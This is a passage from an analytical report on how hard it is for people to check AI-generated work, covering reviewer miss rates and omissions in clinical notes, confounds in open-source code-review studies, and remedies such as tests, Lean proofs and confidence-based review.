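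For an AI tool that is wrong once in a hundred drafts, the miss rates from these experiments may therefore be too low. A more accurate tool can still result in fewer accepted errors overall. Suppose a tool's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, and the reviewer's miss rate rises from 10% to 30% because she has grown used to sound drafts. Out of every 1,000 drafts, she now accepts three defective ones instead of ten. She would have to miss every error to accept as many as before.

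The effect matters more for the value of the human check. In the same example, the reviewer used to catch 90 errors per 1,000 drafts and now catches seven. If she spends six minutes on each draft, her reading time per caught error rises from about 67 minutes to over 14 hours. That may still be worthwhile in a field where one of those seven errors could kill someone.

### Not noticing what is missing

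Even a reviewer who distrusts the tool and reads every word can miss an omission, because nothing in the text shows that something is missing.

Omissions are also more common than inventions in recent studies of AI-written records. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* lists two such studies from *JAMA Network Open*. Grolleau and colleagues found invented content in 2 of 100 summaries written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and omissions in 25. Song and colleagues tested a smaller model and counted one invention and six omissions in 50 notes. Most omissions do little harm, and Grolleau and colleagues rated only one summary as capable of moderate harm.

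According to *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, AI scribes most often leave out patients' social circumstances, normal findings and symptoms that patients report. When a normal finding is missing, a doctor who reads the record later can't tell whether a colleague examined the abdomen and found nothing wrong, or never examined it. Some omissions begin earlier, when the software turns speech into text. O'Kane and colleagues report that speech recognition often drops or garbles answers such as "mm-hm" and "uh-uh", which may be a patient's whole answer to a question about chest pain.

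Clinicians catch some of these omissions. In the Melbourne emergency department, most of the text that doctors added to AI drafts restored information from the consultation. But the edits can't show which omissions the doctors missed. A direct test would remove a known fact from each draft and count how many reviewers put it back. The wrong-advice trials tested false recommendations, so their results may not apply to omissions, the most common fault in AI notes.

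Clinicians also leave things out of the records they write themselves. O'Kane and colleagues found that, in direct comparisons, AI was less likely than clinicians to omit information but invented more. In a study of nurses, about half of the patient problems they discussed aloud never reached the record. An AI note with several omissions may therefore be more complete than the one a doctor would have written. However, a doctor who signs an AI draft may not know that anything is missing, whereas she knows what she chose to leave out of her own notes.

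### Do planted errors resemble real ones?

The value of these experiments depends partly on whether reviewers catch planted errors about as often as natural ones. Catch rates also vary by type of planted error. When Lijo limited the AI reviewer to between one and nine lookups, it caught 89% of the errors in which a figure belonged to another company, but only 44% to 67% of each other type. A figure copied from another company appears twice in the brief, which makes the error easier to spot. If only that type had been planted, the measured catch rate would have been much higher.

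Lijo also planned to test natural errors, but the model that wrote the drafts made none in 140 briefs. The paper cites evidence that planted errors can make reviewers look better at catching mistakes than they are. One possible reason is that an AI model may go wrong most often on hard cases, where the reviewer is also likely to be unsure. The physicians in the first trial could evidently solve most of their cases, since those given sound advice put the right diagnosis first 90.5% of the time. A planted error in a case the physician can solve may be easier to reject than a natural error in a case that also puzzles the physician.

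Other differences could make planted errors harder to catch. Researchers plant serious, plausible mistakes, while natural ones are often trivial or easy to spot. Participants also know no real patient will suffer, so they may check less carefully than they would at work.

Natural errors are much rarer than planted ones, though how rare depends on the model and what it is writing. O'Kane and colleagues' figure of 1.5% invented sentences comes from an evaluation by Asgari and colleagues. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that clinicians in that evaluation checked 12,999 sentences from 18 experimental set-ups. If invented sentences occur at random, a 20-sentence note has roughly a one-in-four chance of containing at least one, far more than the 2 in 100 that Grolleau and colleagues found in summaries.

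A few studies have examined how clinicians handle natural errors. *Black Box Warning* describes one in which software misread heart tracings as atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners. O'Kane and colleagues report that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. If both figures are shares of notes, about one in eight faulty notes still had a significant error after review.

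The table compares these results with those from planted errors. The figures for physicians and radiologists are upper estimates because they include answers that might have been wrong even without the AI.

| Error | Reviewer | Share of items with an error | Share of errors accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted in diagnostic advice | Physicians | 50% | About 38% |
| Planted in mammogram ratings | Radiologists | 30% | 55% to 80% |
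| Planted in company briefs | AI model told the rate was 3% | 30% | 75% |
| Natural, in readings of heart tracings | Clinicians | Not given | 25% |
| Natural, in speech-recognition notes | Human reviewers | 64% | About 12% |

Reviewers accepted fewer of the natural errors, but that doesn't prove that planted errors exaggerate the problem. The two studies of natural errors involved older kinds of software. Speech recognition often produces a word that makes no sense in its sentence, whereas language models tend to make mistakes that read well. The reviewers' tasks also differed. A radiologist who doubts a suggested rating has to rely on her own judgment of the image, but someone checking a dictated note can often tell from the sentence what the speaker meant.

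The most encouraging result with a language model comes from *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, a randomised trial of Google's medical model AMIE. General cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of its responses, and often described them as mild, such as assuming a patient's sex. According to the paper, cardiologists usually identified the hallucinations, and their assessments contained fewer errors overall when they worked with the model. But the 6.5% comes from the cardiologists' own reports, so it excludes any hallucinations they missed.

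## Is the burden caused by the model or by something else?

Researchers who plant errors decide what each reviewer sees, so they know what went wrong when a reviewer misses one. Workplace records are harder to interpret. If AI-written items take longer to check than human-written ones, the model may be poor, the organisation may have given AI its longest jobs, or reviewers may distrust anything they know to be AI-written.

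The model causes the part of the burden that would disappear if a better model did the same tasks for the same people under the same review rules. The table shows what each explanation predicts for AI work, compared with human work or with the time before AI.

| Explanation | Review time per item | Backlog | False acceptance | Correction before acceptance | Comparison that would test it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
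| Poor model | Up | Up | Up | Up | Better model, nothing else changed |
| Stricter review policy | Up | Up | Down | Up | One policy for all work |
| Looser review policy | Down | Down | Up | Down | One policy for all work |
| Unfamiliarity | Up, then falling | Up at first | Up at first | Up at first | Practised and new reviewers, same model version |
| Longer or harder items | Up | Up | Up | Up | The same tasks done by AI and by people |
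| Less experienced authors | Up | Up | Up | Up | The same authors with and without AI |
| "AI-generated" label | Up | Up | Down, if the extra scrutiny works | Up | Identical work, different labels |
| Incentives to submit | Little change | Up | Up | Up in total | Same model, different incentive |
| Duplicates | Down, if easy to recognise | Up | Little change | Little change | Count distinct findings, not reports |
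| Too few reviewers | Down | Up | Up | Down | Same items, more reviewer time |

A stricter policy and a poor model both lengthen reviews, but a stricter policy should let fewer errors through. Harder items and less experienced authors affect these four measures in the same way as a poor model, so distinguishing these causes requires a matched comparison.

### The same items in different proportions

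Suppose a long item takes 20 minutes to review and a short one takes 7.5, whether a person or an AI wrote it. If 60% of AI items are long, AI work averages 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 7.5 = 15 minutes. If 20% of human items are long, human work averages 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 7.5 = 10 minutes. AI work then takes 50% longer to check on average, but the whole gap is a composition effect, caused by the larger share of long items. Buying a better model won't close the gap if that share stays the same.

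Comparing long items with long items and short items with short items removes the effect, as does recalculating both averages for the same mix of lengths. If 40% of the items in each group are long, both averages are 12.5 minutes.

In real cases, length and authorship usually both contribute. If AI items took 10% longer than human items of the same length, the AI average would be 16.5 minutes, 6.5 minutes above the human average. But if the AI items also had the same mix of lengths as the human items, they would average 11 minutes, so authorship would account for only about one of those 6.5 minutes.

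Matching changes by length can also hide a burden that the model causes. If AI writes 300 lines for a change that a person would make in 100, the model has caused the extra reading, but comparing the change with other 300-line changes removes that reading from the result. The adjustment for author, month and size by He and colleagues would miss this kind of burden, so a fair comparison needs an AI solution and a human solution to the same task.

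In open-source projects, AI agents and people do somewhat different work. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) compared 31,268 closed pull requests from agents with 6,135 from people. The two most common kinds of task were the same in both groups, but beyond those, agents did more documentation and testing, while people did more build work and routine maintenance. The number of commits (saved steps) in a change also varied with the kind of task.

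*For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) reduces this problem by comparing agents and people only within repositories that have at least ten pull requests from each. It also compares the size of the pull requests. A pull request's author settles its size before review begins, so review can't cause a difference in size, and any difference suggests that the two groups' work wasn't alike to begin with. A simple count of unresolved pull requests in the study's data would make human work look slower to clear, because the typical human pull request had only 36 days in which somebody could resolve it, while the typical agent one had 50.

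The result can depend on the choice of comparison. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) examined how often reviewers of agents' and people's pull requests referred to code outside the change, a sign of extra work. Adjusted for size, the agent-to-human ratio was 1.15 (95% confidence interval 1.04 to 1.27). Within the same repository and month, it was 1.06 (0.92 to 1.22), which is compatible with no difference. Counting references per comment gave a ratio of 1.24. The researchers added these analyses after seeing their results, so all three are exploratory.

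### An 8.1-point gap that depends on the weighting

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) covers 2,135 open-source repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. The study counted a pull request as AI work if an AI tool had left a trace, such as a signature. From October 2025 to June 2026, somebody other than the author reviewed about 80% of merged pull requests with no trace of AI. The rate for AI pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower.

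That figure counts every pull request equally, so the busiest repositories dominate it. The gap disappeared when Bodkin and colleagues averaged the repositories' review rates, giving more weight to repositories with more core committers, the people who regularly add code. In June 2026, for example, the rates were 78.8% and 71.2% when every pull request counted equally, but 78.2% and 78.1% when repositories were weighted by core committers.

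A made-up example shows how this can happen. A project with 50 core committers reviews 80% of its changes, and one with two core committers reviews 40%, regardless of whether AI or a person wrote them. The large project merges 500 AI changes and 1,000 human ones, while the small one relies on agents and merges 200 AI changes and 30 human ones. Across both projects, people review 69% of AI changes and 79% of human ones. If each project is weighted by its number of core committers, both rates are 78%.

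Both weightings are useful. A randomly chosen AI pull request was less likely to get a human reviewer, which matters to anyone who runs the code. But the contributor-weighted figures suggest this was mostly because of where people used AI, not because reviewers neglected AI work in the typical project.

There may still be a small gap. The contributor-weighted averages for AI and non-AI work don't cover exactly the same repositories. Among 332 repositories that were active throughout, the weighted AI rate was lower than the non-AI rate in eight of the nine months. The median difference was 3.3 points over the whole period, but the gap never exceeded 1.4 points from March onwards. Bodkin and colleagues describe this as no consistent gap, and they give no margins of error for these figures.

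Size also explains why AI code appears to get less attention from reviewers in the same data. In June 2026, reviewers wrote about 1.1 comments per pull request on both AI pull requests and the others. The AI pull requests they reviewed were longer, averaging about 770 lines compared with about 600, so they received fewer comments per thousand lines (1.44 compared with 1.82).

A few prolific accounts can also change an average substantially. About 40 accounts that used automation to submit many pull requests produced 15% of all merged pull requests in spring 2026, up from 5% in early 2024. In June, people reviewed only 20% of these accounts' pull requests, and including them lowers the overall review rate from 77% to 68%. Bodkin and colleagues identified the accounts by volume alone, so some may run ordinary scripts instead of AI.

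A similar contrast appears in Agarwal and colleagues' GitHub data, although their two comparisons use different measures. Half of agents' pull requests (50.2%) received no review comments, compared with 37.9% of people's. When the researchers averaged rates across projects, the shares merged without human review were much closer, at 34.5% for agents and 30.5% for people.

Studies also differ in what they count as a review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that, in repositories shared by agents and people, agents' pull requests were reviewed slightly more often than people's, but 58% of the reviewed agent pull requests were reviewed only by software. About a quarter of the human comments on agents' work were instructions to the agent, compared with under 2% on people's work. Some of what looks like heavy reviewing is therefore the reviewer directing the work, which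 a human author would have done without the reviewer.

### Do newcomers explain it?

If newcomers use AI more than experienced contributors do, the model could be blamed for their mistakes. Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues tested part of this idea in *On Autopilot?* (2026) by identifying who had written each line of existing code in each project. Contributors who had written none of it submitted 67.5% of the pull requests that people made with AI and 61.0% of those made without it.

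Reviewers normally scrutinize newcomers more, so this mix should lead to slightly more review of AI work. Gao and colleagues found far less. The percentages below are calculated from their counts of merged pull requests.

| Author's share of the existing code | No feedback from anyone else, without AI | No feedback from anyone else, with AI | Reviews per pull request, without AI | Reviews per pull request, with AI |
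|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top half of owners | 15% | 61% | 4.98 | 0.62 |
| Bottom half of owners | 23% | 58% | 4.76 | 0.03 |
| None | 23% | 87% | 5.52 | 0.15 |

Among merged pull requests, 79% of the AI ones got no feedback from another person, compared with 20% of the others. The mix of authors explains very little of this gap. If the AI group had the same proportions of owners and non-owners as the other group, its figure would still be about 76%.

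The kind of task may explain more. Gao and colleagues suspect that people use AI for easy jobs, but they didn't check. Many of the non-owners may also not have been newcomers. Their AI pull requests took about four hours to merge on average, which is very fast for a stranger's work. The study measured ownership before each project's first AI pull request and didn't link different usernames belonging to one person, so some apparent newcomers could be staff who joined later, or established developers under another name, who had the right to merge their own changes.

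Comparing each person's work with AI to their own work without it would control for differences between people but not between tasks, because a developer can still choose which jobs to give the AI.

### Stricter standards and the "AI-generated" label

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) apparently draws on the same survey as *Who Pays the Review Cost?*. About 61% of respondents said they required more evidence before approving an AI-written pull request, and 44% would block approval of AI work while doubts remained, compared with 19% for human work. These stricter standards lengthen reviews even if the code is equally good.

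The extra scrutiny may also be a sensible response to worse code. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman and colleagues warn that the cases respondents had in mind may have differed in quality, risk, the contributor's history and the reviewer's familiarity with the code. Separating these causes requires showing reviewers identical work with different labels.

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short files of code. People had written the code before AI coding tools were available, but the researchers labelled some passages as the output of an invented AI tool. Each passage carried the label for some participants but not for others.

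Participants looked longer at a passage when it had the label. The label added roughly 5 seconds to a six-line passage that took about 15 seconds, and 15 seconds, or 60%, to a more complex passage of 25 lines. The distance their eyes jumped between points, which indicates how closely someone reads, didn't change. Many participants said they read AI code more thoroughly, but the recordings show only that they spent longer on it.

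Some of the extra time may have come from the label's contents. The label included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants used the prompt in their review, some by looking back and forth between it and the code. The files also contained planted faults, but Khojah and colleagues didn't measure how many the participants found. The experiment shows that a label can increase review time, but not whether the extra time reduces false acceptance.

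A much larger experiment detected no effect of AI use on reviewers' opinions. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized*, asked 447 Microsoft engineers to review the same four pieces of code, randomly varying whether the author was junior or senior and had used AI or not. The AI label lowered ratings of the author's competence by 0.03 on a standardised scale (95% confidence interval from 0.13 lower to 0.06 higher), which is compatible with no effect. It also made no detectable difference to ratings of the code or the number of comments.

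The same engineers rated the code as worse, less readable and less secure when they thought a junior colleague had written it. A company where junior staff use AI most could mistake this bias for a problem with AI. One limitation of the experiment is that Butler and colleagues included the note about AI in a short description of the change and didn't check whether each participant had noticed it.

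Reviewers' own use of AI may explain why other studies did find a penalty. Butler and colleagues cite an experiment by Gai and colleagues at a large Chinese technology company, where reviewers rated engineers 9% less competent when they had used AI. The penalty came almost entirely from reviewers who had not adopted AI. At Microsoft, 98% of participants used AI to write code. Schilke and Reimann, who ran 13 experiments on trust in people who disclose AI use, found that the penalty was smaller, but still present, among people who favour technology.

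Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept revisions to code labelled as human or AI work, and some of the revisions were wrong. According to Rahman and colleagues' summary, the label had no clear effect, but developers accepted more wrong revisions when the code was more complex. If AI is given the more complex jobs, reviewers will miss more of its errors even when its code is no worse than a person's would have been.

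Doctors also vary widely in how much they edit AI-drafted notes. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words, but individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. The median was about 8% in family practice and 34% in ear, nose and throat medicine. The software may handle some specialties badly, or doctors in those specialties may want a different kind of note. Having several doctors edit the same drafts would show how much of the variation depends on the doctor. The data cover only 960 of the 7,545 notes, which may not be typical.

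### Does practice make checking quicker?

If reviewers are slow because AI drafts are new to them, they should speed up with practice even if the model stays the same. Few studies follow the same people long enough to measure this. In the year-long Freiburg study, Heilmeyer and colleagues found that doctors typed faster as they wrote more letters, whether or not they used AI, so experience probably accounts for some of the AI users' gain.

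Writing speed isn't the same as checking speed. A pilot study in palliative medicine, *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, graded an AI scribe's drafts over time for two trainee doctors. The drafts' organisation and usefulness improved significantly for one doctor but not for the other. The scribe also saved time compared with dictation for only one of them. Two people are too few to show what usually happens.

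Software also changes while people learn to use it, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Doctors interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes* noticed that upgrades had made the drafts more formal and less repetitive. METR's two trials have the same problem, because both the tools and the developers' experience with them changed between the trials.

New reviewers can help separate the effect of a model upgrade from the effect of practice. Suppose reviewers took ten minutes per draft when a tool was introduced and take seven minutes six months later, after an upgrade. If a comparable newcomer takes eight minutes with the upgraded version, the upgrade saved about two minutes and practice saved about one.

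Open-source records show no obvious sign that reviewers are learning to check agents' work faster. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that the time taken to merge agents' pull requests stayed largely stable from quarter to quarter. But merge time includes waiting, so reviewers could have become faster while their queues grew.

### More submissions, or too few people

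Incentives are one reason a backlog can grow even if each item takes no longer to check. Suppose a model produces 1,000 possible security flaws, of which 100 are real. A careful user checks them and reports 150, of which 90 are real. If a project offers a large reward, she checks less and reports 600, of which 98 are real. The share of real reports falls from 60% to 16%, although the model is the same.

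Testing this explanation requires changing the reward while people keep using the same model. curl's experience can't settle it, because the project stopped paying for reports at about the time better AI tools arrived. At the company He and colleagues studied, output barely changed when the chief technology officer announced the target but rose when developers began using AI. This suggests that the target mattered less than the tools, although it may have led some developers to adopt them.

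Better models can lead to more duplicate reports, because many people using the same capable tool find the same flaw. Counting distinct flaws as well as reports helps identify this repetition. If reports double but the number of distinct flaws stays the same, the extra work comes from duplicates, and a more accurate model won't reduce it.

A shortage of reviewers should affect human-written work too. In the AI repositories, reviewed pull requests with no trace of AI received an average of about 1.4 comments in early 2024 and 1.1 in June 2026, while their average size grew by more than half. This fits a shortage of reviewer time but doesn't prove it, because some of those pull requests contain AI code that left no trace, and automated reviewers may have taken over some of the commenting.

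The best test would randomly assign some teams more reviewer time and leave their work unchanged. If the main problem is too little reviewer time, those teams should clear their queues and catch more errors. If the main problem is the model, they will also catch more errors, but each item will still take a long time to check.

These causes also multiply each other, so an organisation can't always attribute a separate share of the burden to each. If the number of items doubles and each takes 20% longer to check because the model is poor, total work rises to 2.4 times its earlier level. Fixing the model would cut that to 2.0 times. Without the growth in volume, the same fix would save half as much, cutting the total from 1.2 to 1.0 times.

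### When fewer recorded defects mean less checking

It's also possible to blame a poor model too little, because reviewers record only the defects they find. In Naito's notation, if *V* is the number of outputs, *p* the share that are defective and *d* the share of defects that reviewers catch, they record *Vpd* defects and miss *Vp*(1 − *d*).

Suppose 1,000 outputs arrive each month, 10% are defective and reviewers catch 80% of the defects. They record 80 and miss 20. The volume then doubles, the model stays the same, and the hurried reviewers catch only 30%. They record 60 defects and miss 140. The monthly report shows a quarter fewer defects from twice as many outputs, which makes the model appear much better, even though seven times as many defects get through.

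Quick merges can be misread in the same way. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* found that agents' pull requests merged faster than people's in every quarter, and suggests that they may increasingly need less review effort. The faster merges could also mean that nobody read the changes. A lack of comments doesn't prove that nobody did, because, as *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* points out, a maintainer can inspect a change without leaving a trace.

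Unequal checking can also make a model look worse than it is. Suppose AI and human work contain 100 defects each, and reviewers catch 80 in the AI work because they read it suspiciously, but only 50 in the human work. The log would then list 60% more defects for AI work. Planting errors in both kinds of work can correct for this. If reviewers catch 80% of the errors planted in AI work and 50% of those planted in human work, dividing each count by its catch rate gives 100 defects for both. The correction works only if reviewers catch planted and natural errors equally often.

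### A study that could separate the causes

Researchers could have an experienced doctor and an AI model each write discharge summaries from the same records for several hundred completed hospital cases. They should leave the summaries at their original length, because when the task is the same, wordiness is the writer's fault. Including summaries from both an older and a newer model would show directly how much the burden depends on the model.

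The reviewers should already have spent months checking drafts from the models in the study, and the models should stay the same throughout the experiment. Each reviewer would see a given case only once, in a randomly chosen version, so that she couldn't learn the answer from another draft. All summaries would have the same layout and no author's name. Afterwards, the reviewers would guess who had written each one. If they did no better than chance, neither a label nor a recognisable style could explain the results.

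All reviewers would follow the same policy, with the same access to the record, the same standard for acceptance and enough time to apply it. Researchers would plant the same kinds of error, including omissions, in some of the human and AI summaries, but rarely enough that reviewers didn't expect them. Independent experts would then check every accepted summary against the record, without knowing who wrote it, who reviewed it or what the reviewer had changed. They would identify any unplanted errors that reviewers had missed and determine whether the reviewers' corrections were right.

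Differences in review time would be fairly easy to measure. If times typically vary by eight minutes around the average, about 250 reviews per group give an 80% chance of detecting a two-minute difference. Measuring differences in miss rates would take far more reviews. For the same 80% chance of telling a 20% miss rate from a 30% one, each group would need about 290 defective summaries. If one summary in ten is defective, each group would have to review 2,900 summaries, which would take over 480 hours at ten minutes each. The true numbers would be higher, because one person's reviews tend to resemble each other.

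If AI summaries took longer to check than the doctors' summaries under these conditions, needed more correction and left more errors uncaught, the model would be the cause. If they did no worse, researchers could restore the conditions of ordinary work one at a time. They could label the AI summaries, bring in unpractised reviewers, let staff choose which cases to give the AI, or double the number of summaries per shift. They could then estimate how much each condition adds to the burden by measuring the extra review time and missed errors after each change.

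## What makes checking cheaper without letting more errors through?

A reviewer can halve her review time by reading half as much, but she will usually accept more errors. In Lijo's theory, she can save time on error-prone drafts and still accept fewer defects if the defects become quicker to find. Authors can help by attaching evidence that she or a computer can test quickly. Other remedies don't speed up the check itself, but reduce the number of items people check, shift some of the checking to authors or AI, or limit how much work arrives.

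### Evidence attached to the work

| Evidence | Question it answers quickly | Questions left for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Link to a source passage | Does the passage exist? | Does it support the claim? What did the draft leave out? |
| Automated test | Does the code pass? | Does the test cover the behaviour that matters? |
| Working exploit | Does the attack succeed? | How serious is it? Has somebody already reported it? What is the right fix? |
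| Machine-checked proof | Does every step follow? | Does the formal statement say what was meant? Is the result new? |

A source link saves a reviewer from searching a long document for one figure. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, tested AI models on real investment-fund filings and found that 93% of the passages the models cited in one task, and 92% in another, appeared in the filings. Software can flag the ones that don't. But a real passage may not support the claim, and links can't reveal omissions, the most common fault in AI-written clinical notes.

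Quick checks also help only if somebody acts on the results. When researchers audited 2.5 million biomedical papers, publishers had done nothing about 98.4% of the papers with invented references, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*. The researchers want publishers to check references automatically before publication.

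Tests can spare reviewers from reading code that doesn't work. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes an experiment in which an AI model submitted work in every trial, but only 44% of its submissions passed an external test. A reviewer who ran that test first could send back more than half the submissions unread. The test has to come from someone other than the model that wrote the code, because a model that misunderstands a task can make the same mistake in both the code and its tests.

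### What a Lean proof settles

Mathematics has the strongest evidence of this kind. In Lean, a programming language, an author can write a theorem and its proof precisely enough for a computer to check whether each step follows from earlier ones. The computer checks the last step of a long proof as strictly as the first. Authors can leave a gap by writing "sorry", which makes Lean accept a step without proof, or by adding an assumption as an axiom, but Lean can list both. When OpenAI released ten results with Lean proofs in August 2026, the files contained no "sorry", according to Quartz (2026).

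It is harder to tell whether the formal statement says what mathematicians meant. For example, the twin prime conjecture says that for every number N, there is a prime p larger than N such that p + 2 is also prime. Suppose the author leaves out "larger than N" in the Lean version. Then p = 3 works for every N, because 3 and 5 are both prime. Lean would correctly accept the proof, but the author would have proved a trivial statement instead of the conjecture, which is a famous open problem.

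Someone who knows the field therefore has to read the formal statement and every definition it relies on. That usually takes much less time than reading the proof.

### OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts produced by an unreleased AI model. They cover 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation on about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The average result took about as much computing as ChatGPT Pro uses in three hours of thinking.

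Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported in late November that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. If each family has one main result, experts have to check the remaining 216 or so by reading the argument. At an illustrative two weeks each, this would take one mathematician more than eight years.

Within a day of releasing its math papers, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because one proof had a sign error and the other two relied on that proof. The proof checker Lean would have rejected the faulty step. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI says it found the problems in an internal audit, but Infobae's November report credits outside experts.

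The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts make up 2.4% of the release. This figure counts only problems found within a day, and some revisions just clarified a statement or updated a citation, so it isn't an error rate. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that he expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

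OpenAI could better estimate how many of its unformalized results are false by choosing some at random and trying to write Lean proofs of them. If five of 100 turned out to be false, about 5% of the rest would probably be false. OpenAI can't estimate this from the results it has already formalized, because they may have been the easiest or the most reliable.

Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thinks OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Experts could then have started with the results that need the least checking. OpenAI might also have been able to formalize more results before the release. Its model took 88 hours to find its claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluids, and another 17 to formalize and verify it, according to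 Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. But more than half the main results still had no Lean proof seven weeks after the October release, so formalizing may often be harder than that example suggests.

A verified proof can still be of little use to other mathematicians. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory, and considered only seven relevant. Only one had a Lean proof. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. Lean can establish that such a result is true, but mathematicians also want to know why, so that they can use the idea elsewhere.

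### Checking only what the tool is unsure about

Where software can't verify the work, as with a clinical note, reviewers may be able to concentrate on the parts most likely to be wrong. Ahuja measured how much this could save in financial document work, such as extracting fees from a fund document or checking whether an account balances. Four AI models did six tasks in three ways, producing 5,093 "elements", Ahuja's term for individual pieces of output such as a fee or an account balance.

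Suppose an AI model extracts 1,000 figures, 50 of them wrong, and gives a confidence rating for each. A reviewer starts with the lowest ratings. After 490 figures she has corrected 40 errors, so ten remain, or 1% of the total. If the firm tolerates a 1% error rate, she can stop there, and the review burden is 49%.

In real work she doesn't know that ten errors remain. She needs a rule, such as "check everything rated below 95%", based on earlier work with known answers. Ahuja therefore set the cut-off on half the cases and tested it on the other half:

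| How the AI worked | Correct elements | Review burden | Stayed within the 1% limit | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 96.2% | 100% | 20 of 20 | 9.7 seconds |
| With citations and confidence ratings | 94.8% | 49% | 17 of 20 | 11.9 seconds |
| With citations, ratings and a self-check | 94.8% | 44% | 16 of 20 | 22.1 seconds |

The 20 in the fourth column are combinations of an AI model and a task. According to Ahuja's abstract, only the self-check method broke the error limit, but the method without a self-check also broke it in three of the 20. The two methods' counts differ by one combination.

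The figure in the first row is 100% by definition, because Ahuja counts everything as needing review when there are no confidence ratings to sort by. A firm could still sort by task. Every model extracted the fund details with 100% accuracy, so a firm that had established this through audits could check very few of them, with or without ratings. Accuracy on reconciling accounts was only 80%, and one model scored 32%.

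### Why the confidence ratings may fail

The ratings only weakly distinguished correct elements from incorrect ones. When one of each was picked at random, the correct element had the higher rating about 63% of the time without the self-check and 65% with it, compared with 50% for guessing. For summaries of real filings, the figure was 52%. Ahuja had set 70% as the minimum for real use.

Such ratings could halve the review burden partly because some tasks contained almost no errors. When all the work is correct, a reviewer can safely skip any half of it. The average reduction therefore doesn't show that ratings would be safe to rely on for harder tasks.

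Ahuja also calculated the burden with the best cut-off chosen in hindsight. For the self-check it was 47%, higher than the 44% in the test, where the cut-off was chosen in advance. A cut-off chosen in advance shouldn't give a lower burden than the best one in hindsight if both keep to the same error limit. It was most likely too lax in some cases, which fits the four combinations that exceeded the limit.

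No human reviewers took part, and the calculation appears to assume that they would correct every error they inspected. If the reviewer in the example read everything but missed a fifth of the 50 errors, ten would remain. If she read only the 490 least confident figures with the same care, she would miss eight errors there and never see the ten among the figures the AI was most confident about, for a residual error rate of 1.8%.

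A cut-off can also stop working when the model or the documents change, and most of Ahuja's documents were synthetic and cleaner than real ones. Firms would therefore have to keep checking a random sample of the skipped items. Lijo's rule can require hundreds of audits that find no errors before checking stops altogether.

Even the answers used to set the cut-off may be wrong. In one of Ahuja's cases, the answer key classified a client incorrectly. Two models lost marks for classifying the client correctly, while a third seemed perfect because it had made the same mistake as the key. Ahuja discovered this only because the results looked implausible.

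### Do AI reviewers reduce the burden?

Some organisations have a second AI system, or a second pass by the same one, check the work before a person does. In Ahuja's test, the self-check increased the share of cited passages that existed from 93% to 95%, but it didn't improve accuracy. Compared with the plain answers, accuracy rose in four combinations and fell in 11, a difference that could be due to chance. These results apply to an AI model rereading its own work, and a separate model might do better.

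Newman and colleagues also asked developers whether they used AI to review code and how hard they found it to keep up with the volume. None of four measures of AI use or exposure was linked to less difficulty. Developers who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty.

AI reviewers may still help even if the developers who use them find it harder to keep up, because those developers may have more to review. Suppose one developer has 20 changes a week to review and AI cuts her time on each from 30 minutes to 20. She spends 400 minutes a week on review, 200 fewer than she would without AI, while a colleague with ten changes and no AI spends 300. Newman and colleagues' interviews suggest that heavy workloads do lead people to adopt AI. About 82% of respondents had already used it for review, so those who hadn't may be unusual in other ways as well.

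About 68% of respondents said AI made their reviews faster and 11% said slower, while 78% said it made their reviews better and 4% said worse. These are impressions, and developers have previously misjudged how AI affects their speed.

AI comments also create checking work. Some 89% of respondents checked whether the comments were valid or relevant. More than half said the comments missed important issues (54%) or were too wordy or complex (53%) at least half the time. One interviewee described a comment that sounded reasonable but made no sense, which could lead an author to introduce a new fault while trying to fix one that didn't exist. After relying on AI, 46% worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient.

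A trial that randomly assigned AI reviewers to teams and audited the merged code could show whether the reviewers save time without letting more errors through.

### Should a person have to approve every change?

Some people want to remove human code review altogether. Newman and colleagues cite Monperrus, who argues that coding agents have superseded human inspection, and the company StrongDM, whose rules for its agents include "Code must not be reviewed by humans." OpenAI has also built software with little or no human involvement.

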